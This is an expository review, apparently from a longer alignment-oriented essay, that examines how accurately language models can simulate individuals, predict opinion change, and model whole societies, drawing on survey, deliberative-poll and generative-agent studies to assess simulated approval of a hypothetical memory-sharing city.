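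### What designers would have to trust

| | Coherent extrapolated volition | Christiano's 2012 construction | Delegation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Models of humankind, plus what the AI knows | A mathematical model of one person | A real person's judgment of her next day |
| Computes | What people would want if they knew more, thought better and grew up further together | What she would conclude with unlimited computing power | Whom each delegate would choose next |
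| Returns | The wishes they would largely share | A utility function, or a number for the AI to raise | The last delegate's opinion of each plan |
| Depends most on | Rules of extrapolation that nobody has written | The good sense of a person whom nobody can check or stop | Every link in the chain, and honest predictions from the AI |

Christiano's 2012 construction is the most exact of the three, but only about who does the thinking and with what computer. It gives no assurance that the conclusions will be good. The chain is less precise, but its early predictions can be checked because the real Ana lives through its first links. The AI can predict on Monday what she will say on Tuesday, and on Tuesday somebody can ask her. The other two procedures offer no such early check, because their first output comes from people who have already changed a great deal.

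Nobody has implemented any of the three proposals. Since 2025, researchers have trained AI on simulated verdicts that involve far less reflection, such as those of Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers. The 2026 post for IDA skeptics explains the case for relying on present judgment rather than simulated reflection. As a modest next step, researchers could test the first link of a delegation chain by asking a few hundred people to choose between predicted versions of themselves, then checking a day later how accurate the predictions were.

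## How accurately AI can simulate a particular person

The scores of 85 and 55 for the memory-sharing city are useful only if the simulations have high fidelity, meaning they answer as Ana herself would. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) distinguishes fidelity to a particular person from general human-likeness, since a chatbot can pass for human without resembling anyone in particular.

Researchers usually measure how accurately a model simulates someone by giving it a lot of information about her, holding back some of her answers, and having it predict them. People often answer the same question differently two weeks later, because they misread it the first time, were in another mood, or never had much of an opinion. So researchers ask everyone twice and compare the model's accuracy with test-retest agreement, the share of answers that stay the same, rather than with 100%.

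A simulator can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose Ana answers yes to some question nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a simulator that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. So a simulator that beats her own consistency doesn't necessarily understand her better than she does.

### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

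*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most thorough tests. The Stanford-led team recruited 1,052 US adults, using quotas to approximate the national population. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story, family, work, health, money and politics. They then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, played economic games for real money, and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

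For the 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers ran the simulations on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each prompt contained information about one person and up to four questions, and the model had to predict that person's answers. Some prompts gave only age, gender, race, political ideology and party. Others gave the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers, or both. The researchers always removed the answers to be predicted. They also dropped 27 GSS questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, which left 150.

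The crude baseline in the results table gives everyone the most common answer. The last column shows how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency each method closes.

| Method | GSS accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics only | 60.4% | 5% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
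| Opus 5.5 with interview and survey | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned open model with interview and survey | 75.2% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

For the best prompted simulation, the calculation is

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 ≈ 0.67.

Two hours of conversation and a long survey get the model about two thirds of the way to simulating a particular person accurately. This is a good result, and far better than using demographics alone, which barely improves on the crude baseline.

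The 85% accuracy often cited for this study's AI simulations of individuals is their accuracy divided by people's own retest accuracy, as Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The figure comes from the 2024 version of the study, which used an older model. On the same scale, the best prompted simulation now scores 0.92, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 0.75 (59.3 / 79.5) without any information about the individual.

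The fine-tuned model scored highest, at 75.2%, but Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions it later had to predict. Designers judging an unfamiliar world wouldn't have such answers, because nobody has yet lived in a place like Ana's city for ten years. The prompted simulations are the fairer comparison because they didn't use other participants' answers, and they still did well. A conventional statistical model needed about 840 other people's answers to each question to reach 72.6%.

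The interviews contained the answer to about one GSS question in ten, and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. Someone who says she is a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Randomly deleting 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a much shorter interview might do nearly as well. But the interview has to cover something relevant. Ana can't describe what it is like to have her neighbour's memories, so the simulator would have to work from what she says about neighbours and privacy.

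Accuracy also depends on the type of question. It is lower for graded answers, such as a score out of 100 for a city, than for yes-or-no answers. Simulations given both the interview and the survey matched 84% of people's yes-or-no answers but only 63% of their graded answers. When people answered the graded questions again two weeks later, they matched 72% of their own earlier answers.

The simulations were also much more consistent than the people. When the researchers ran the interview-plus-survey simulations twice on 200 participants, 95% of the GSS answers stayed the same, compared with 80% for the participants. A simulated Ana who gives the city 85 every time could make the real Ana seem more certain than she is.

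After collecting the data and doing the initial analysis, three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. The paper still reports some unflattering results.

### Choices with money at stake

The clearest failure was in the economic games, where interview and survey data did not make predictions more accurate than demographics did. In one game, participants got $3 and could send any of it to a stranger, who received triple the amount and decided how much to return. In another, four people each got $4 and could put some into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Park and colleagues converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1. The average prediction error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interview and survey data. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own retest error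 was 0.21.

Real participants sent 68% of their money in the first game and contributed 74% in the second, while the fully informed simulations sent 52% and contributed 56%. Park and colleagues call this hyper-rationality, meaning that simulated people do more to maximize their own earnings. That fits the second game, where each dollar contributed to the common pot brought the giver back only 50 cents, but not the first, where strangers returned enough that sending everything would have earned the most. The paper also gives a simpler explanation, that the model has a default. With no information about anyone, it sent and contributed half, and the interviews barely changed this.

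This matters for hindsight verdicts because Ana's ten years in the city would consist largely of choices in which she has something to lose, such as whether to open an embarrassing memory to a neighbour who needs to see it. A simulator that predicts her stated opinions fairly well could still get many of those choices wrong, and so produce a future Ana who differs from the person she would have become.

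### The missing dissenters

Simulations that predict individuals accurately can still misrepresent the group. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions. Compared with using demographics alone, adding interviews and surveys closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between simulated and real people. Seven of the distortions shrank but did not disappear, and the eighth, hyper-rationality, did not shrink. In the five experiments, simulations based on demographics exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, compared with 4.9 for those given interviews and surveys.

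For an approval signal, the most worrying distortion is probably compressed variance, in which simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. The standard deviation of simulated GSS answers was 0.70 of the real figure with demographics and 0.87 with interviews and surveys. Even at 0.87, a simulation can leave out many people at the extremes.

Suppose 1,000 reviewers would give the city scores that follow a bell curve, with an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 20. About 23 of them would score it below 25, which we can call a strong objection. A simulator that gets the average exactly right but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.87 of its real size would predict only 11 strong objectors, and one that shrinks it to 0.70 would predict 2. Comparing averages would not reveal either error. If a rule stopped any plan to which more than 2% of reviewers strongly objected,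 real reviewers would stop the city, but both sets of simulated reviewers would let it through. In a population of a million, even the better simulator would miss about 12,000 strong objectors.

The simulated people's attitudes also matched their political ideology more closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the real participants. So the objectors missing from a simulation may often be people whose views don't fit their politics, and recruiting reviewers from every party would not easily replace them.

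*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in simulations of people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. Simulated people based only on demographics gave answers too close to the average, got too many finance and arithmetic questions right, and said "don't know" too rarely. Giving the model about 175 of each person's other survey answers reduced these problems but didn't eliminate them. Too few "don't know" answers would be a problem when evaluating proposed worlds, because "I can't tell whether this city is good" is a reasonable response that designers need to hear.

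Part of the cause may be the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models predicted what a person would say next in a conversation, before and after this training. The assistant versions gave much higher probability to their own replies than to what people wrote. The original versions gave the two about equal probability, and their replies were more varied. The best results came from having an original model generate several replies and an assistant model choose among them. The tests covered ordinary conversation, not the opinions of known individuals, but they suggest that some of the missing variety can be recovered.

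### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

The GSS is a favourable test in some ways. It is famous, so the models' training data probably includes a great deal about it, and the survey-based simulations were given each person's answers to similar questions. Peng and colleagues set a harder test using digital twins, which are language models supplied with detailed information about a real individual, in this case answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, finances and background. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to attitudes towards hiring algorithms.

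For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers matched the ranking and relative spacing of the real answers perfectly, and 0 would mean that they didn't track the differences between people. The average was 0.20. Twins that had only demographic information got 0.145, so the hundreds of extra answers helped only a little. Peng and colleagues compare 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence.

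They also calculated accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with the error measured as a share of the scale. The full twins scored 0.748, a model given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

Two simulators can have the same average error even if only one ranks people correctly. Suppose Ana would give the city 30 and her neighbour would give it 50. A simulator that predicts 40 for both is off by 10 points each time and doesn't show who likes the city more. One that predicts 40 and 60 is also off by 10 each time, but gets the order right. An approval rule with a fixed threshold needs accurate scores as well as the right order. If the threshold is 50, the second simulator puts the neighbour 10 points above it, when her real score is exactly 50.

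These results are much less encouraging than Park and colleagues', partly because the two studies calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 for the interview simulations on the personality test. They calculated it across each person's five traits, so a simulator does well if it predicts that someone is more agreeable than anxious, as most people are. When they compared people with one another on each trait, as Peng and colleagues did, the correlation for the same simulations was 0.56.

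Better models explain some of the rest. On the GSS, replacing the older GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of interview simulations from 65.6% to 69.4%. Peng and colleagues' twins gave answers closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented, while Park and colleagues' newer simulations were closer to the people. But Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got the correlation above 0.23. The questions themselves probably matter a lot. Peng and colleagues' twins reproduced people's well-known tendency to stick with a default option in a classic experiment from the literature, but not in a new one.

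A question about a city of shared memories is very new, so the 0.20 figure is probably a better guide to it than the GSS results are. The twins also differed from their human counterparts in ways that would favour the city. They gave answers more accepting of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted online advertising as less of an intrusion on their privacy. If simulated reviewers are systematically relaxed about technology and privacy, a planner will find it easier to get approval for worlds with a lot of technology and little privacy.

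Averages over many people were only somewhat better. The twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly as precise as asking ten people. For any question that present-day reviewers can answer, asking ten of them would usually be better.

### What relatives get wrong

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient is too ill to decide on treatment, and they often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates separately answered questions about hypothetical treatments. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them as their surrogate, or if the two had already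 discussed the patient's wishes.

This 68% and the simulations' 72.8% come from different questions with different numbers of possible answers, so comparing them doesn't show that AI knows people better than their families do. The medical figure does show that society already accepts quite inaccurate predictions when somebody has to decide and the patient can't. That justification is weaker for Ana, because she is healthy and available, and the decision about her city can wait.

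In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized patient preference predictor, a language model fine-tuned on material from the individual patient, such as her writing and past treatment decisions. They were responding to critics of an earlier proposal to predict a patient's wishes from those of people with similar demographics. The critics had objected that this was the wrong kind of evidence. If 80% of women Ana's age would refuse a ventilator, that may be a good reason to bet that Ana would too, but it isn't her reason for refusing. Earp and colleagues argued that a model trained on her own words would come closer to her reasons.

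The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who had pressed the objection against the earlier predictor, also rejected the personalized one as neither feasible nor desirable. The evidence on feasibility is mixed. The GSS results suggest that personal material adds a great deal to demographics, but the digital twins had plenty of it and still answered much like the demographics-only versions. Sharadin's side has a point about desirability that higher accuracy wouldn't answer, since a model could correctly predict Ana's refusal from a pattern in her vocabulary unrelated to why she would refuse.

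The medical studies also measure accuracy imperfectly, because they compare the relative's prediction with what the patient says, while she is still well enough to answer, about a state she can only imagine. Nobody can ask her again once she is unconscious. A relative who correctly guessed that she would come to accept life in a wheelchair would be scored as wrong if she said today that she never could.

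Tests of AI simulations have the same limitation: in all of them, the correct answer is something a real person said about the world she already lives in, usually in a questionnaire. The 85 and the 55 depend on Ana changing her mind, and predicting that is a different task from predicting what she thinks now. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy of the best prompted simulation fell from 72.8% to 70.7% when it was compared with answers participants gave even two weeks after their first set.

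## Whether AI can predict how people's views would change

To produce the 85 or the 55, a simulator has to predict how ten years in the memory-sharing city or a century of study would change Ana's opinions. Researchers have tested AI on smaller changes, from the effect of a single message to shifts in opinion over generations.

### The effect of a message

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly split people into groups, show the groups different messages, and ask everyone the same question. The difference between the groups' answers is the effect of the message. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 70 such experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 answered as imaginary participants who had seen each message, and the researchers calculated the predicted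 effects from its answers. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. GPT-4 might have read about some of the results, but the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data.

The final paper, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, came out in *Nature* in July 2026. It again found strong correlations, but also that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. The economist Steve Bickley says GPT-4 roughly doubled them, and taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* notes that human forecasts also overestimate effects.

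A high correlation can hide this error. Suppose the city's average score is 44, and three essays about it would raise that by 1, 2 and 4 points. Predictions of 2, 4 and 8 points would correlate perfectly with the real changes, but they would put the city at 52 with the third essay alone, above the 50 it needs, when its real score would be 48. Halving every prediction would fix this only if the exaggeration were always twofold, and the simulations in the 1,052-person study exaggerated effects by much more than that.

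Predictions are less accurate in other settings. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results of 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that compare many interventions, though expert forecasters did no better. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes a method that predicted the outcomes of 276 real-world economics experiments with 78% accuracy but had trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. A city of shared memories would involve at least social norms and ethical dilemmas.

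Predicting how an effect varies between people also seems harder than predicting the effect itself. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. It would be an interaction if a trial year made sociable people like the city more and shy people like it less. For Ana, who is shy, that interaction would matter more than the average effect.

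Training on more experiments helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments and improved predictions even for studies the model had not seen. But most of these tests compare predictions with the difference between groups of people who each saw one message, so they don't measure whether a model can predict which individuals changed their minds.

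### Opinions before and after deliberation

Deliberative polls come closer to what the reflective Ana would do. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it properly (*DeliberationBench*, 2026). Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading material, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts with opposing views. Then they survey everyone again.

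In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used data from America in One Room, a deliberative poll of 526 registered voters in 2019. They gave language models 13 demographic facts about each participant, then asked the models the poll's questions before and after a balanced briefing. Five questions measured agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements about the opposing party's supporters, such as that they don't know enough. The last column compares each model's average change with the participants' average change.

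| | Change in hostility | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

None of the five models did better than assuming that nobody would change, which gives an error of 0.21. DeepSeek came close because it predicted almost no change.

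Three of the models got the direction right, but this may be weak evidence that they can predict how people's views would change. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the simulated voters' hostility still fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. That was a larger drop than real voters showed after several rounds of political discussion.

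The comparison is a bit unfair because the real voters met one another and questioned experts, while the simulated ones only read. Wali and Tayyab also ran three of the models on just 100 simulated voters. But adding discussion did not reliably help. With it, GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on one of the five hostility questions instead of four, but Gemini's exaggeration grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, where it moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 questions.

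*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who chose a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated citizens from the records of real respondents, giving each an age, sex, province, occupation and party. These simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

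At the start, between 29% and 89% of the simulated citizens favoured resuming construction, depending on the model. By the end, between 31% and 49% did, so all six models produced a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel recommended resuming it.

All six models already knew the real result and gave it correctly when asked directly. To check whether this knowledge was distorting the simulation, Jang and colleagues gave the plant a fictional name, but this brought no model more than two points closer to the real panel. So simulated people may not reach the real result even when it is in the model's training data. Similarly, a model may know how people tend to change but not apply that knowledge when it plays one of them.

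The debates seem to have made little difference. When each simulated citizen wrote alone, without seeing anyone else's arguments, the final shares were within nine percentage points of those from the debates. This is awkward for procedures like coherent extrapolated volition, which depend on what people would want after influencing one another. A transcript can look like a lively exchange even if the participants would have reached much the same views alone.

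The simulated citizens were swayed far more by arguments they were told were their own. Jang and colleagues showed them an argument against their current position and varied the label giving its source. When the label said they had written the argument themselves, 81% to 93% switched sides. Fewer switched when the label named nobody, and fewer still when it named another participant. In separate debates on other policy questions, about half the agents changed sides when nothing reminded them of their starting position, but far fewer did when the prompt restated it in one line.

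In a simulation of Ana reflecting for a century, most of the model's input would be text it had already written as her, so one stray early paragraph could determine her final score. The simulation's designers could also make her stubborn or easily swayed by choosing whether to remind her that her score started at 30.

A richer simulation might do better, since this one gave each Korean citizen only five personal details and left out the experts and moderators who took part in the real session. The ground truth is also limited because the organizers did not release individual answers from the later surveys. Many people could have switched in both directions even though the total only moved from 59.3% to 59.2%.

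### Years and generations

Surveys that repeat the same questions for decades allow tests over longer periods, because researchers can hide one year's answers from a model and see whether it predicts them. Kim and Lee's *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) applies language models to survey data this way and also estimates counterfactual trends in public opinion.

The hidden answers are a solid ground truth, but how hard they are to predict depends on which year is missing. If 40% of people agreed with a statement in 2010 and 50% did in 2014, then 45% is a good guess for 2012, even without knowing why opinions were changing. Predicting 2026 from data that stops in 2014 is much closer to what designers need. Even then, the language model's training data may include reports of the 2026 results unless it ends before they came out.

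These surveys also usually sample new people each time. Public opinion can shift as older people die and younger people replace them, even if nobody changes their mind. A model could predict that shift perfectly without helping to predict how Ana's views would change.

In *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu and colleagues use nine centuries of text and 18 language models representing different periods. They worry that AI trained on today's values will entrench today's moral mistakes, just as AI trained in an earlier century might have entrenched the mistakes of its time. They set three tasks: tracking values as they change, predicting how they will change next, and managing how humans and AI influence each other's values. Their baseline methods include algorithms that extrapolate from past changes.

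The second task is the relevant one for reflective verdicts, and the natural way to check such predictions is to compare them with what people later wrote. Modern models were trained on those later texts, so asking one to predict nineteenth-century views on slavery from eighteenth-century books would mostly test its memory. Models built to represent a historical period avoid this problem only if their training never included anything later. Fine-tuning a modern model on old books would change how it writes but might not remove much of its knowledge of later history.

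There is also little history to learn from. Nine centuries contain only eight transitions from one century to the next, and for most of that time the few people who left writing behind were unrepresentative. Views on slavery changed through wars, laws and economic interests as well as argument, while a reflective verdict is meant to come from thinking alone. If moral views got worse in some century, the most accurate algorithm would predict that decline.

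### Testing predictions about selves who don't exist

Even better tests can't supply a record of people who lived in a city that was never built, or who thought about it for a thousand years. According to Stanford University (2025), Anthis warns that language models standing in for human subjects don't generalize well to new settings, though he is optimistic about fixing such problems. An alien way of life would be an extreme example of a new setting.

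Simulators' poor results on a few days of discussion are a good reason to distrust their account of how Ana would reason. But those results don't show that a simulator would fail to predict the effects of living in the city for ten years, because large changes are sometimes easier to predict than small ones. It is fairly safe to say that a person who moves abroad for ten years will get used to the food, but hard to say whether a briefing will move someone's answer by a fifth of a point.

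To test whether AI can predict how people's views would change, researchers could interview several hundred people in depth who are about to emigrate or have a first child, then have a simulator predict what each will say a year or two later. They should publish the predictions before the follow-up survey, so that the answers can't be in the training data and nobody can adjust the method afterwards. TechRadar's *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses* (2026) describes a partial precedent, in which GPT-4 predicted how 600 people would answer personality questions before any of them had done so, but did not predict how their answers would change.

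Overall accuracy would be a poor way to score the results. Suppose that 20 out of 100 migrants change their minds. A simulator that predicts no change for anyone is right about 80 of them. A second simulator that predicts 20 changes and gets 10 of them right is also right about 80 people (70 who stayed the same and 10 who changed), but only its predictions help identify who changes. The researchers should also compare the simulator with the migrants' own predictions about themselves, and with a simple rule that predicts the average change from earlier studies for everyone. A comparison group of similar people who stayed at home would help separate the effects of moving from the effects of getting older.

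Success would be encouraging, but language models have been trained on many accounts of emigration and parenthood, and none of life with a neighbour's memories. The most useful tests would therefore involve experiences with few or no written accounts, such as using a new kind of device released after the model was trained. If accuracy held up as the experiences became less familiar, designers would have some reason to trust a prediction about the city. If it fell to the level of the simple rule, the 85 would be little better than a guess. Even an accurate prediction that a new mother will be glad she had her child would not answer Harman's objection to relying on that gladness.

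Reflection is harder to test because researchers can observe it for years at most. But they could check some of the problems Carlsmith raised. They could ask volunteers to study a question for six months, randomly assign them to read the same books in one of two orders, and have a simulator predict how far apart the two groups will end up. If the simulator predicted agreement but the groups ended up far apart, its predictions would obscure disagreement that designers need to know about before they rely on a single reflective score.

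## Simulated societies living under changed conditions

Ana's experience of the memory-sharing city would depend on how everyone else behaves, so even a perfect prediction of her own reactions would not be enough to show what living there is like. She might enjoy it if her neighbours share only weddings and holidays, but she might not if they share their worst weeks at work and expect the same from her. A simulator that models Ana alone has to assume how her neighbours behave, and this assumption could affect her score more than anything she said in an interview.

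Small differences between people can also have large effects on a group. Suppose the city has 100 residents, and each will open their painful memories once enough others have. One resident needs nobody else to go first, another needs one person, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first resident shares, then the second, and eventually all 100 do. But if the resident who needed one person to go first needs two instead, nobody follows the first resident. A simulator could therefore be right about 99 of the 100 residents and still be wrong about how many people in the city share. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example like this in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical one doesn't.

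Researchers therefore simulate whole groups, usually with generative agents, language models that each have a persona, a memory and the ability to plan. Experiments with real groups are often very expensive. *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (2025) notes that real experiments with universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, have cost billions of dollars and spanned decades.

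### How a simulated town works

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a small town called Smallville with 25 residents. Each resident started as a paragraph describing their job, personality and relationships, and ChatGPT generated everything they did afterwards. The researchers note that describing agents as "deciding" or "remembering" is shorthand, much as it would be for characters in a Disney film.

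Each agent has a memory stream, a dated list of everything it has observed. The list soon gets too long for the language model to use all at once, so the program picks out the entries with the highest scores:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scales recency, importance and relevance to between 0 and 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. The language model rates each event's importance from 1 to 10, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how similar the memory's text is to the current situation.

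These settings suited a simulation that lasted two days. Before scaling, a memory that hasn't been retrieved for a week has a recency of 0.995¹⁶⁸ ≈ 0.43, and after a year its recency is practically zero. If designers used the same settings for Ana's ten years in the city, ordinary memories of her old town would rarely reach the language model. She would then have little to compare the city with when they asked for her score.

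The second component is reflection. Two or three times a day, the model reviews an agent's 100 most recent memories, works out what questions they could answer, and stores general conclusions as new memories. This can change who spends time with whom. When the researchers asked a student called Klaus which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he only passed in the dormitory, without reflection, but Maria, who shared his interest in research, with it.

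The third is planning. The model drafts each day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would have lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch seems reasonable each time. A server tracks the town's people and objects and adds nearby events to each agent's memory, and the agents can change their plans in response. If a user sets a stove on fire, for example, the agent cooking breakfast turns the stove off.

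To see whether the agents would coordinate, Park and colleagues gave one of them, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two days, 12 other agents heard about it, and five came. The other seven stayed away for fairly realistic reasons. Three had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plans to go.

Other behaviour was less convincing. Agents entered shops that had closed and walked into an occupied single bathroom. They were also too agreeable, which the researchers attribute to the training that makes ChatGPT follow instructions. Isabella rarely refused anyone's ideas for the party, including a Shakespeare reading, and later claimed to be very interested in literature. Agents like this in Ana's city would probably let any neighbour see any memory, so the simulated city would have few disputes about privacy because of the chatbot's training.

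### Adding roads, prices and institutions

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 10,000 agents in an environment with much more structure than Smallville, which has shops but hardly any economy. Each agent has a profile, needs, attitudes and six emotions rated from 0 to 10, which influence where it goes, whom it contacts, how much it works and what it buys. Ordinary software calculates things a language model might make up, such as how long a bus journey takes or how much tax somebody owes.

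The environment has three parts. The urban part uses real maps and simulates traffic. In the social part, agents send messages to family, friends and colleagues, and a supervisor can block messages or users, as a social media company might. In the economic part, firms pay wages and adjust prices, a government collects income tax, and banks pay interest on savings.

Some behaviour follows formulas instead of the language model. Once an agent needs, say, a café, the probability that it chooses café *j* is

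*P*(*j*) = (*S*ⱼ / *D*ⱼᵝ) / Σₖ (*S*ₖ / *D*ₖᵝ),

where *S* is a café's attractiveness, *D* is its distance, and β sets how much distance puts people off. If two equally attractive cafés are 1 km and 2 km away and β is 2, the agent picks the nearer one 80% of the time. This is a sensible way to model an ordinary city. But people who can recall a friend's day without meeting her might care much less about how far away she lives, and nobody knows what β would be for them.

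The size of these simulations can be misleading. Piao and colleagues report 5 million interactions, but of the roughly 492 per agent per day, about 466 are requests for information from the urban part of the environment and only nine are messages to other agents. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes an even larger simulator, OASIS, which supports up to a million agents and shows polarization and herd behaviour. Simulating more agents makes it possible to study such effects, but it doesn't make each agent's behaviour more accurate.

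### Basic income and a hurricane

For their basic income study, Piao and colleagues created agents with the demographics of Texan cities where a real trial had taken place. They ran the economy twice, once with every agent receiving $1,000 a month from the 96th step onward and once without the payments. Over the next 24 steps, agents who received the money consumed more and scored lower on a standard depression questionnaire than those who didn't. The researchers say this resembles what happened in Texas and validates the simulation's realism.

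This is the closest existing experiment to a hindsight verdict from a whole society, because the researchers changed the conditions, let the simulated people live under them, and then surveyed those people. But Piao and colleagues' comparison with Texas is weak validation, because it covers the direction of two effects, not their size, and random guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time. Most people would also guess that extra money leads to more spending, and the language model's training data probably includes reports on real trials. The model economy leaves out unemployment, wage bargaining and public spending, as the researchers acknowledge, so it could not show much about how basic income affects jobs or what governments would have to cut to pay for it.

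Piao and colleagues had better data for their hurricane study, in which they simulated 1,000 residents of Columbia, South Carolina, during Hurricane Dorian in 2019 and gave them weather updates as the storm approached. Before it arrived, 70% to 90% of the agents in each area travelled on a given day. This share fell to about 30% during the storm and then recovered. The researchers compared the agents' daily trips with real mobility data for the same nine days and found a similar drop and recovery, with some differences around the peak of the storm.

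This simulation, at least, could have been visibly wrong. However, the comparison uses normalized trips, so it tests the shape of the curve more than the number of trips. A simple rule that most people stay home during a hurricane would also produce a drop and a recovery. The study is decent evidence that simulated people can react sensibly to a familiar emergency over a week or so, but it provides little evidence about how they would behave over ten years in a city unlike any other.

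Simulations can also be used to search for better policies. In another of Piao and colleagues' studies, six research teams tried to persuade 200 simulated residents of Beijing to travel in greener ways. The teams could talk to residents, put up posters for 1,000 each or make city-wide announcements for 10,000, with a total budget of 100,000. The next day, all six teams had reduced carbon emissions and improved residents' answers to a survey about green habits. *PolicySim* (2026) goes further by optimizing policies inside the simulation. Both approaches favor whatever works on simulated people, including messages that work only because simulated people are unusually easy to persuade. The Beijing study did not test the six campaigns on real residents, so it can't show how much of their success depended on this.

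### Simulated Canadians judge an AI strategy

*Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) came closest to what reviewers would do in the four-step proposal. The researchers wanted to know how adults with different skills might receive Canada's national AI strategy, published in June 2026, which promised free AI training for everyone and help for businesses that adopt AI.

They created 3,200 personas from the Canadian part of an international survey of adult skills, using weights to represent the population. Each persona included details such as age, education, job, health, personality and use of digital technology. One was a man over 55 in good health who was out of work, had never used a digital device, and thought you can't be too careful with people. GPT-5-mini played all of them, in the language of the original respondent's questionnaire (English or French).

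Each agent read short descriptions of 20 policies from the strategy. It gave a first reaction and then rated each policy from 1 to 6 on three questions:

- whether it supported the policy
- how effective the policy would be at improving AI literacy among Canadian adults
- how likely the policy was to benefit the persona directly

The agent justified each rating and suggested changes that would make the policy work better for someone in its circumstances. The table shows the percentage of ratings in the upper half of the scale, grouped by how much the persona used digital technology at home.

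| Question | All agents | High use | Typical use | Low use | No use ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 90.4% |
| Personal benefit | 56.4% | 63.4% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 12.3% |
| Effectiveness | 35.9% | 39.1% | 37.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% |

Das and colleagues call this pattern "conditional endorsement", meaning that the agents supported a policy's goals but doubted that it would reach everyone. Free introductory AI courses were the exception, since agents with lower digital use more often expected to benefit from them than agents with higher use did (94.8% against 82.9%).

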